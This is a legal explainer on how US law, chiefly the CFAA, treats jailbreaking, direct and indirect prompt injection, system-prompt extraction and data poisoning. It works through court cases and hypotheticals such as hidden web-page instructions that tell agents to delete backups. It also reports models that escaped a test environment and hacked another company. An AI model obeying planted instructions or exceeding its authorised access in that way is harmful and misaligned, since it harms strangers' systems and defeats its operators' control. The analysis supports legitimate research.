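# The legal status of adversarial testing and deliberately triggered AI failures

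## What does it mean to trigger an AI failure on purpose, and which laws apply?

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means trying to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail or misbehave in order to learn how it does so. AI companies test their own models this way, as do contractors, academics and reporters. Thieves and vandals use many of the same techniques. Most of the law that applies to all these groups is older than the systems. Congress passed the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in 1984, and the rules on fraud, negligence and contract are much older. Courts and prosecutors now have to apply those rules to systems that a person can sometimes make misbehave with an ordinary sentence. Most of the cases and commentary so far come from the United States.

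### Ways of making a system fail

AI models can do things their developers do not want them to do, such as explaining how to build a bomb. A guardrail is training, a filter or an instruction meant to prevent such outputs or actions. A jailbreak is a user input that bypasses a model's guardrails.

Prompt injection is a closely related technique. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that it works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text that a developer meant as material to process can work as a command. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding text, for example to make a shop's customer-service bot ignore the shop's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the text sits in content, such as a web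 page or an email, that someone else's AI system will process and may follow. Whoever plants the text needs no account with the company that runs the model, and may never learn whose system processed it.

Legal writers do not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that some "prompt injection" violates the CFAA, but most of what it describes is jailbreaking.

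An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it or misbehaves. The classic cases involve images, and Vassilev and colleagues mention some that made vision systems misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs and others that sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which added noise led a medical diagnostic system to classify abnormal X-rays as normal.

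In data poisoning, someone alters material that developers may use to train a model, so that the model learns something wrong. Developers gather much of that material from the public internet, so a poisoner may not have to break into anyone's computer.

Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention.

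### The people who do it

In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation has authorised to imitate an attacker. The AI field borrowed the term but uses it more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that companies promise not to punish well-meant testing, applies the term to outsiders who probe released systems with or without the company's explicit consent. The term therefore does not show whether a tester had permission.

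The tester's relation to the developer matters more. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors and third-party evaluation by independent people. Staff work on their employer's instructions. Contractors have an agreement that can specify what they may do and to which systems. An independent researcher often has only a customer account and the terms of service, the contract a user accepts to use a company's product.

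According to *FLARE-AI*, independent testers nevertheless have advantages that the others lack, because there are far more of them, they have no conflict of interest and they can react quickly when a problem appears. But their legal position is the weakest. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

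Lawyers and officials often ask whether deliberately triggering an AI failure counts as good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix flaws while avoiding harm. Journalists and campaigners fit that description less well than academics do, because they may provoke a failure to show it to the public and leave the company to fix it. Attackers can type the same words into the same system as researchers, but they have other aims, such as stealing data, obtaining forbidden output or causing damage.

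### Crime, tort and breach of contract

Three different kinds of case can follow from a test, and they expose the tester to very different losses.

A crime is conduct that the state forbids and punishes. Only the government brings criminal cases, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explains in *Civil or Criminal?*, and the victim is not a party to the trial. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (Berris and Foster, 2024) lists imprisonment, fines, forfeiture of assets and restitution among the federal penalties. A conviction also leaves a criminal record. But *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) notes that the government can decline to prosecute even when it knows that someone has technically committed a crime.

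A tort is a wrongful act or omission that injures someone and breaches a duty that comes from the law rather than from an agreement. The injured person or company sues and must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence" that is lower than the one in a criminal trial. A losing defendant normally pays compensation. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), someone who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage may owe the owner $3,000. Courts can also add punitive damages for especially bad conduct and order a defendant to stop.

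Negligence, or causing harm through carelessness, is among the most common torts. Others, such as battery, require intention. In a few areas, including the sale of defective products, the injured person need not show carelessness. An employer is generally liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, so a company may have to pay for harm its in-house testers cause.

Only someone who has agreed to a contract can breach it. Park and Albert give the example of a researcher who wants to test a friend's home security system. Only the friend has accepted the company's contract, which prohibits testing, so the researcher cannot be liable for breaching it, though other laws may still apply. If she then installs the company's software and clicks "I agree", she may be bound as well.

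The other party to the contract can sue for compensation, but the sum is usually small for a minor breach. Companies seldom think a lawsuit is worth the expense and bad publicity, and far more often they close the account. For someone who studies that company's model, this can be worse than paying damages because it ends the research.

One test can give rise to all three. A tester who damages a company's server may have broken a criminal statute, harmed the company's property and violated its terms of service. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that the CFAA's prohibitions are criminal, but that a person who suffers loss from a violation can also sue under the Act. The company may therefore still have a claim even if a prosecutor decides not to charge the tester.

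### The range of laws

Park and Albert list eight main areas of US law that can create risk for security researchers. The CFAA covers access to other people's computers. Ordinary copyright law covers copying and modifying software, while section 1201, a separate part of copyright law, forbids circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Contract law covers terms of service. Defamation law matters when a tester publishes false statements that damage a company's reputation, and trade secret law matters when the tester uses confidential information. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting other people's communications. Export rules limit the transfer abroad of some unpublished security technology.

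Their guide, written for security research in general, observes that a project's legal risk often comes from its mundane details and has little to do with what is new about it. This applies well to AI testing, where how the tester opened the account may matter as much as what she asked the model.

Fraud law is a possible ninth area. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, describe how they came across the problem while planning a study of commercial systems that check people's ages online. They designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, but it still required giving the systems false information, in part with government identity documents, and fraud law turned out to be the bigger obstacle. They see the same difficulty in much AI research, where testers may use invented identities or feed a system false data to see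 how it responds.

Jakobsson and Myers argued in a 2006 book on phishing that researchers do not defraud anyone because they do not intend to benefit from the deception. Xiao and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than that. If they are right, researchers who believe they no longer face prosecution, only lawsuits, are too confident.

### Four questions

Liability under most of these laws depends on what the person did, who permitted it, what the person intended or knew, and what harm followed.

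Someone who types a jailbreak has used a product, but a prosecutor might say that she bypassed a barrier, and a company might say that she broke an agreement. Each law covers different conduct. Even within the CFAA, obtaining information through unauthorised access is one offence and intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands is another, so a test can fall under one provision but not the other.

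Authorisation means permission to access or use a computer system in a certain way, given by someone with the right to grant it. Older software often had one obvious owner to ask. AI products tend to have several layers, as Vassilev and colleagues observe: one organisation may train a model, another may build an application on it, and the application may draw on documents and websites that belong to others. The developer's consent to a test does not obviously cover the customer whose data the application holds.

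Next comes the mental state, which is what the law requires a person to have intended, known or disregarded before it holds them guilty or liable. Federal criminal law has no uniform set of definitions. Courts sometimes borrow four terms from the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates them with a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant:

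- A customer who throws the glass at someone below, hoping to hit him, acts purposely.
- One who drops it into the crowd acts knowingly, if he is practically certain that it will hit someone but does not have that as his goal.
- One who sets it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall and hit someone, acts recklessly.
- One who sets it there without thinking of the danger, when a reasonable person would have thought of it, acts negligently.

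Adversarial testing is hard to place on this scale. The tester means to make the system fail, but she often cannot say what the failure will be, since the purpose of the test is to find out. Much may then depend on which risks she foresaw and what she did about them.

A negligence claim requires an injury, and courts have been less willing to hear such claims when the only loss is economic, such as missed revenue. The defendant is also typically responsible only for injuries she could reasonably have anticipated. Criminal law can be stricter, because some offences don't require anyone to have been harmed. Under the CFAA, for instance, obtaining information through unauthorised access can be an offence in itself.

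### Five cases

The answers to the four questions vary a great deal from one test to another. Five cases show how much.

- The chatbot case. A researcher opens an account with a company that hosts a chatbot, accepts the terms of service and jailbreaks the model to see which forbidden answers it will give. She uses nobody else's password and sees nobody else's data.
- The web page case. A tester hides instructions in a page on his own website to find out whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, will obey them. The agents that read the page belong to people he has never met and who have not agreed to take part.
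- The downloaded model case. A researcher downloads a model whose weights the developer has published, and strips out its guardrails on his own computer. He never connects to the developer's systems while he does so.
- The road case. Someone alters a traffic sign or blocks a sensor in order to confuse a self-driving car. The car is on a public road, where there may be passengers, other drivers and pedestrians.
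- The outside system case. A company tests its own AI agent on what it takes to be its own equipment, and the agent reaches computers that belong to strangers. Nobody at the company told it to go there. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models whose capabilities it was testing had left the test environment and hacked another company, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026).

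## Is tricking an AI system a form of hacking?

Two of the five cases, the chatbot jailbreak and the web page with hidden instructions, depend mainly on the CFAA. Neither tester steals a password or gets past a login page. Whether either has hacked anything depends on a few terms in the statute that Congress wrote in the 1980s and left mostly undefined.

### What the statute forbids

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with intruders in mind. Berris writes in *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), a primer for Congress, that by many accounts the Act's history begins with the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager strays into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. The 1984 version covered three narrow kinds of conduct. The current Act covers seven, including computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and extortion.

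Prosecutors first used the Act against Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 lost control of a self-copying program he had written as a proof of concept. A mathematical error made the program spread so fast that it slowed about a tenth of the computers then on the internet (Matwyshyn and Pell, *Broken*, 2019).

The offence closest to the everyday idea of hacking is in section 1030(a)(2)(C). A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant:

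- intentionally accessed a computer,
- had no authorisation to do so, or exceeded the access he had,
- obtained information as a result, and
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost anything connected to the internet.

The basic offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony punishable by up to five years if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the defendant acted for financial gain, among other grounds.

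Section 1030(a)(5)(A) differs in that it does not mention access. It applies to someone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. It does not cover a person who sends text on purpose but intends no damage, although (a)(5)(B) and (C) cover some people who cause damage recklessly or by accident after gaining unauthorised access.

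The Act defines "damage" and "loss" separately. Damage means that a system, a program or the information on it has lost some of its integrity or availability. Deleting a file impairs its integrity, and overloading a server impairs its availability. Loss is measured in money and includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system to its earlier condition, as well as revenue lost and costs incurred because service was interrupted.

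Subsection (g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, but only if the violation involves one of five listed kinds of harm. Plaintiffs nearly always rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The other four are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal government computers. A plaintiff who relies only on the $5,000 loss can recover only economic damages.

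Most published decisions on the Act come from private lawsuits, as Berris notes, and courts must give the words the same meaning in criminal cases. So an interpretation that a company wins against a competitor can later help a prosecutor. Matwyshyn and Pell call this "doctrinal swapping" and consider it one of the Act's basic faults.

### Gates up or down

For years courts disagreed about whether people who had permission to use a computer were hacking if they broke the rules for using it. Lori Drew, an adult, used a fake profile of a teenage boy on the social network Myspace to deceive a thirteen-year-old girl, who later killed herself. Prosecutors argued that Drew had accessed Myspace's computers without authorisation because its terms of service required truthful registration details. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but in 2009 the judge threw out the verdict. He reasoned that if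 every deliberate breach of a website's terms were a crime, people would have no fair warning of what the law prohibited and the police would have no guidelines for enforcing it.

Other courts read the Act more broadly. As late as 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that in some parts of the country a researcher might violate the Act merely by testing a system in a way its terms prohibited.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money from an FBI informant to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three.

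Under the Act, a person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to get information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The government thought this covered anyone who obtained information in circumstances the owner had prohibited, but the Court thought it covered only those who obtained information from parts of the computer that were off limits to them. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) explains that the result is a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either may or may not enter a computer, and the same is true of each area within it, such as a file, folder or database. If he may enter, his reasons for doing so do not matter. Van Buren was allowed to open the licence plate records, so opening them for a corrupt purpose did not violate the CFAA, though it may have broken other laws.

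A password counts as a gate, but it is less clear what else does. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. In another, it linked authorisation to authentication, meaning whether a person's credentials let him past the gate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the decision has eased but not removed researchers' worries about the Act.

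After *Van Buren*, a term of service that forbids customers to jailbreak a company's model looks like a restriction on what a person with access may do, much like the police department's rule in that case. If the terms forbid competitors to open an account at all, that is a condition of entry, and the Court left open whether written terms alone can impose one.

A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., had already addressed a similar problem in March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (also cited as *Sandvig v. Sessions*). Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether the algorithms of hiring websites discriminate by race, gender or age. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They would mark every profile and posting as fake and pay any fees. But the sites'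 terms prohibited false information, so the researchers asked the court to rule, before they began, that prosecuting them would violate their freedom of speech. The government said they had nothing to fear, but a senior Justice Department lawyer testified that a prosecution on such facts was not impossible.

Judge John Bates did not rule on the free speech question, because he decided that the plan would not violate the CFAA. He reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning that they are committing a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". Where a criminal statute remains ambiguous, courts must choose the narrower reading. In his view, a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password, which checks whether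 the user has a right to enter.

This is about as favourable a test as an AI researcher could hope for, but it comes from a single trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts. Judge Bates also did not decide whether using false or borrowed real-world credentials, such as somebody's business licence, would break the law. Nor did he decide whether a letter telling a particular person to stay away can close a site to them when it is open to everyone else.

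### Is a guardrail a gate?

Ryan Calo, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the stop sign experiments, raised the general problem in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, a 2018 essay. Hacking had meant breaking into a computer, they observed, but it had become possible to manipulate a machine learning model without breaking into anything. They left open whether the CFAA covers such tricks. They worried that the mismatch between law and technology would let some harmful conduct go unpunished while deterring useful research.

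The Act centers on access and damage, and neither concept fits these techniques well. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) took up this point but still found likely violations in several scenarios. In one, an attacker used an online platform and "altered the integrity of the output", which the paper treated as enough for a violation. *Van Buren* has since made the access part of that reasoning much harder to defend when the person has a valid account, but it did not decide whether a manipulated output is damage.

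Kilovaty makes the fullest case for liability in *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), following the steps he set out in a shorter 2024 essay. Under *Van Buren*, the test is whether a technological gate blocks the user. He argues that a guardrail is such a gate because its code separates permitted content from prohibited content. In his view, a user who knowingly gets around that code gains access the developer did not authorise. She also obtains information, and it makes little difference whether the computer had stored it or generated it on the spot. The wording of a prompt can prove intention, since nobody adds a string of strange symbols to a question by accident.

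The last two steps seem sound. The statute requires "information" but does not say that it must have existed beforehand, and most people who jailbreak a model know what they are doing. It is harder to show that a jailbreak bypasses a gate.

The test in *Van Buren* depends on which areas of a computer a user may enter. A customer who asks a chatbot for a cake recipe and one who tricks it into giving instructions for a bomb are both using the same model through the same text box. The model generally composes the bomb instructions, as it does the recipe, rather than retrieving them from a locked folder. It is therefore hard to identify an area that only the second customer entered.

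A guardrail also usually responds to what a user asks without checking who she is, and it would refuse the same request from any other customer. This makes it more like the police department's rule about proper searches than the login Van Buren used, even though software enforces it. Under Judge Bates's test, which requires authentication, an ordinary jailbreak would not be unauthorised access.

Kilovaty anticipates part of this objection. He cites Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, who distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and concedes that this distinction is hard to apply to AI. He replies by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary website form and the database carries them out. Kerr considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty says prompt injection is similar because it also makes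 a system perform an action that its code normally prevents.

Tricking an AI system technically resembles SQL injection, since both exploit a system that confuses data with commands. But SQL injection typically lets a person read or alter stored records they had no right to touch, so it fits the idea of entering a closed area. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem gives the user no access to such records. The analogy works much better when a user tricks an AI system with database access into showing her another customer's file.

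*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by contrast, doubts that tricking an AI system is hacking. It describes a person who rephrases a refused request as a classroom exercise and gets an answer. The paper accepts that she has bypassed a weak restriction but considers it a stretch to call this hacking in the statutory sense. It takes the same view of someone who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already given him the whole model. The argument against CFAA liability is even stronger in this second case, because he is working on his own computer.

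Albert and colleagues are less certain. They distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection, and attempts to extract information, which fall under (a)(2), from attacks that harm the system, which fall under (a)(5). They think "a reasonable case can be made" that both kinds of injection violate the Act, even when the tester acts in good faith, but they also see room for narrower readings.

In their view, much depends on how a court understands the structure of an AI product. In a typical product, the user's text first passes through a safety filter. The software then combines it with a system prompt, which contains developer instructions that users normally cannot see, and sends both to the model. The model's answer may pass through another filter before it reaches the user. A company could describe the filters as gates and what lies behind them as closed areas. The obvious reply is that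 every customer's question goes through the same filters to the same model, so the model cannot be closed to customers. And if the guardrail consists only of training, there is no separate barrier, just a model that tends to refuse.

The company has a better argument about the system prompt itself, because that text existed before the user arrived and the developer meant to keep it hidden. A court could treat it as a file behind a closed gate. But the software feeds the text to the model in every conversation, and it stays hidden only if the model doesn't repeat it, which makes it harder to argue that the text was locked away.

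Kilovaty would have prosecutors concentrate on serious cases, such as malicious code and sexual images of children, rather than pursue every jailbreak. He suggests that the law should perhaps look more at the content and the user's state of mind. That may be sensible policy, but (a)(2) does not distinguish between dangerous and harmless information. If a guardrail is a gate, someone who gets a chatbot to tell a forbidden joke has committed the same basic offence as someone who obtains malware from it. The majority in *Van Buren* would probably be uneasy about this result, since it rejected the government's reading partly because that reading would have criminalised using a false name on a social network.

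So a guardrail is usually better understood as a rule about what a permitted user may ask. The chatbot researcher has her own account and sees nobody else's data, so under present law she has probably not violated (a)(2), though this is not certain. Albert and colleagues also raise a possible defence under the First Amendment, which protects speech, since a prompt may be just a sentence in English. A court would not need to consider that defence if the Act did not apply to the prompt.

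### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

American courts have come closest to this question in a group of lawsuits between medical AI companies. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued its Canadian rival Pathway Medical and Pathway's chief medical officer in Massachusetts in February 2025. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), the officer registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida and then tried repeatedly to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. The company alleged violations of the CFAA, theft of trade secrets, circumvention of copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition.

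OpenEvidence acknowledged that companies commonly test one another's products, and compared this to a soft drink maker buying and tasting a competitor's drink. It argued that prompt injection was like sneaking into the competitor's premises to get the recipe. This comparison assumes that prompt injection is a kind of break-in, which is the point in dispute. The officer had sent questions to a chatbot that existed to answer questions, so one could as easily compare him to a customer who tries to trick a salesman into telling him the recipe, which may be dishonest but is not a break-in.

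Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives a very different account. Pathway says the dispute concerned a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot revealed nothing and only repeated that the question was outside its scope. It also says that the officer, a licensed Canadian doctor, had no American identification number but used his own name and email address, and that OpenEvidence's head of engineering had done something comparable on Pathway's site.

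Pathway then challenged the CFAA claim on three grounds. It argued that the Act does not apply to public websites, and that anyone could use a limited version of OpenEvidence without logging in. This argument was good for the limited version but weaker for the full version, which OpenEvidence said was only for licensed medical professionals. If the form for entering a number was an authentication gate, using someone else's number to get through it is much closer to conventional hacking than anything the officer typed afterwards. Judge Bates had left a nearly identical situation undecided.

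Next, Pathway argued that it had obtained nothing. This argument is risky because the Act does not expressly require the information to be secret or valuable. If the access was unauthorised, even an unhelpful reply might be enough. The Act also punishes attempts, so a prosecutor would not necessarily need to prove that the extraction succeeded.

The third argument was about whether OpenEvidence had suffered a loss within the meaning of the Act. OpenEvidence said it had spent "well over $5,000" investigating and blocking accounts that it associated with Pathway, and claimed to have lost customers. Pathway replied that blocking a competitor's accounts does not count as a loss. It relied on a passage in *Van Buren* explaining that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and nobody had corrupted or slowed anything at OpenEvidence.

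OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025, before a judgment on any of this. It did so without prejudice, meaning that it could sue again. Doximity had bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The dispute with Doximity, which had countersued, lasted another year before the two companies settled, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). None of the three suits produced a final judgment on whether extracting a system prompt violates the CFAA.

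### Damage and loss in the chatbot case

The arguments about loss apply directly to the chatbot researcher. Suppose that she publishes her jailbreak and the company decides to sue. It might add up its costs like this:

| Cost | Amount | Is it "loss"? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs to find out what she obtained (30 hours at $100) | $3,000 | Arguably, as the cost of responding to an offence and assessing damage |
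| Building a stronger filter (25 hours at $100) | $2,500 | Doubtful, because it improves the system instead of restoring it |
| Advice on public relations | $2,000 | Probably not, because her test did not interrupt the service |

The company cannot count all of the $7,500 total. It may sue if a judge accepts both the log review and the filter, which together bring the loss to $5,500. Without the filter, the loss is $3,000 and the claim fails unless the company can show one of the other listed harms. Under Pathway's reading of *Van Buren*, even the $3,000 may not count, because the researcher harmed no data or equipment.

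Engineers' time is expensive, so a company that wants to show $5,000 in losses often can if courts accept this kind of bill. But the company must also prove that she violated the Act. If she had authorisation and caused no damage, it does not matter how much the company spent studying her conversation.

She probably didn't cause damage under (a)(5)(A) either. She knowingly transmitted information by sending the prompt, but a typical jailbreak changes neither the model nor the answers that other customers receive. The company could argue, as *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggests, that she impaired the integrity of the output. But the only output affected was the answer to her own question, and it was the answer she wanted. Her legal risk would be greater if she deliberately crashed the service, or if her test left behind something that altered later answers to other people.

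Kilovaty also points out that criminal cases can depend on the value of the information obtained, which may be hard to determine. An (a)(2) offence can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, a threshold separate from the $5,000 of loss that a private plaintiff needs. Customer lists have a market price, but it is unclear how to value instructions for making a drug when similar instructions are in a library.

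Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but that policy does not stop companies from suing. Companies also use the word "hacking" loosely. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. Albert and colleagues cite this as a sign of how a developer might describe a researcher, but OpenAI was making an argument in a copyright case, not a claim under the CFAA.

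### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 also involves guardrails, but the facts are much worse for the defendants. Microsoft filed the case under seal in federal court in Virginia in December 2024, with the CFAA among its claims. The group allegedly used stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers' software to Microsoft's AI service, ITPro reported in *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft found that someone had collected the keys from public websites.

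According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group altered the services' capabilities and resold access, along with detailed instructions for producing harmful content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the judge let Microsoft seize a website the company called central to the scheme. In February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint identifying developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). No decision on the merits has been reported.

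Microsoft can win under (a)(2) without showing that a guardrail is a gate, because an API key is a credential, and using a stranger's key to enter a paid service is unauthorised access under practically any reading of *Van Buren*. Bypassing the guardrails makes the conduct more harmful and may support other claims. But a victory for Microsoft would have little bearing on a researcher who jailbreaks a model through her own account. It would put her at risk only if she used someone else's key, even one the owner had left on a public page.

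### The web page case

In the web page example, it is not obvious that the tester accesses anyone's computer, because he only posts text on his own site, which the agents then visit.

In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a 2026 article in a student policy journal, Khanna sees a gap in the law. The agent goes through every gate legitimately, because it has its owner's permission to read the page and use the owner's accounts, and the person who planted the instructions does not go through any gate. An attack can therefore succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access, at least on a strict reading of *Van Buren*. Khanna wants Congress to amend the Act to cover a system that someone has induced to act outside its user's aims.

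A ruling from August 2026 makes the meaning of "access" more important. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep such products out of its store, and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity did not comply. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. She found that the users' consent was probably not enough without Amazon's (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

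Precedent supported her. In an earlier case about Facebook, which Jones Day discusses in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a site's owner can withdraw a company's permission to access the site by sending it a cease-and-desist letter, even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. An AI tester who continues after receiving such a letter is in a far weaker legal position than one who has only broken the terms of use.

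But on August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, set aside the order against Perplexity. The court decided that Amazon would probably lose because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It mattered that only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers analyse what the browser sends and return instructions for navigating, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA. Because the order was preliminary, the court was predicting who would win, and its ruling did not end the case.

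The web page tester could use this ruling in his defence. If a company that sends an agent step-by-step directions does not access the computers the agent visits, a man who merely publishes text seems even further removed. But the reasoning can also be used against him. The Ninth Circuit attributed the access to the user because she had given the agent its task. Once hidden text has taken over the agent, it is carrying out the tester's task without its owner's knowledge, so a court might well attribute the access to the tester.

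Prosecutors have another option that Khanna's account leaves out. Under 18 U.S.C. 2(b), a general federal statute, a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is as guilty as if he had, even if whoever carried it out was innocent. If the tester could not lawfully open a stranger's mailbox, it may also be unlawful for him to get the stranger's AI agent to open it. The gap in criminal law is therefore narrower than it first appears, though no reported appeals decision has applied the rule to a hijacked AI agent.

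Even if the tester does access a computer, the result depends heavily on what he asks agents to do in the hidden text. If he asks them only to add a harmless word to their summaries, he may obtain no information from anyone's computer, in which case the (a)(2) claim fails. If he asks them to report back to his server, he obtains at least a little information. If he asks for their owners' emails, he obtains the kind of information the Act protects, from people who never agreed to the test.

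The same is true of damage under (a)(5)(A). Khanna doubts whether ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command". This doubt seems unnecessary, because the list includes "information" and a sentence that an agent obeys is in practice a command. It is harder to say whether a tester causes a transmission when an agent chooses to fetch his page and then decides what to do with it. Khanna reports that criminals have already published hidden instructions to delete backup directories. Deletion is clearly damage, so someone who intends it is a natural target for prosecution under (a)(5)(A). A tester who asks the agent for a harmless word neither intends nor causes damage.

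The losses he causes are also harder to predict than those the chatbot researcher causes, because he does not know how many agents will read the page. If 50 owners each spend $100 checking what happened to their systems, together they lose $5,000. The Act allows losses from a related course of conduct to be added up across many computers, but only in cases the government brings. If the private owners sued together, he could argue that each had lost only $100.

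The government may also be more likely to prosecute him than the chatbot researcher. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), this includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order does not change the elements of the offence, but someone who hijacks other people's agents fits its description better than someone who gets a chatbot to give forbidden answers.

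Some hidden instructions can be penalised under rules other than the CFAA. On August 6, 2026, a Connecticut judge penalised a man representing himself for putting white text on the white background of his court filings, telling any AI system that reviewed them to agree with him. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, believe this was the first US decision to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court. The judge had noticed the odd white gaps while reading the filings on paper. He did not have to decide whether the man had accessed a computer, because court rules already require people to file documents in good faith.

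## What does a company's permission cover?

The chatbot researcher has probably not hacked anything, but she has broken the agreement she accepted when she opened her account. If the company had given her written permission for the test, she would have had little to fear from the company. How well such permission protects a researcher depends on which tests and systems it covers, and on whether the company had the right to give it.

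### How companies give permission

Most people who use a hosted model have only the permission in its terms of service. These terms usually incorporate a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. Breaching the policy therefore also breaches the terms, as Longpre and colleagues explain. Usage policies prohibit requests for many kinds of lawful output.

Companies' researcher access programmes give the applicants they select extra benefits, such as free credits or a closer look at how a model works. In 2024 some programmes did not tell applicants that they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

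A vulnerability disclosure policy lets anyone test the systems it lists, and sets out what testers must avoid and how they should report a flaw. Typical rules require researchers to stop if they come across other people's data, and to keep the flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A bug bounty adds a reward. Both come from conventional computer security, and many do not cover jailbreaks.

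Companies also contract individually with outside evaluators, who may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving groups that study cybersecurity and biological risks versions of its models both with and without safety mitigations. An uninvited researcher has to bypass the guardrails to study the same things.

### The rules in early 2024

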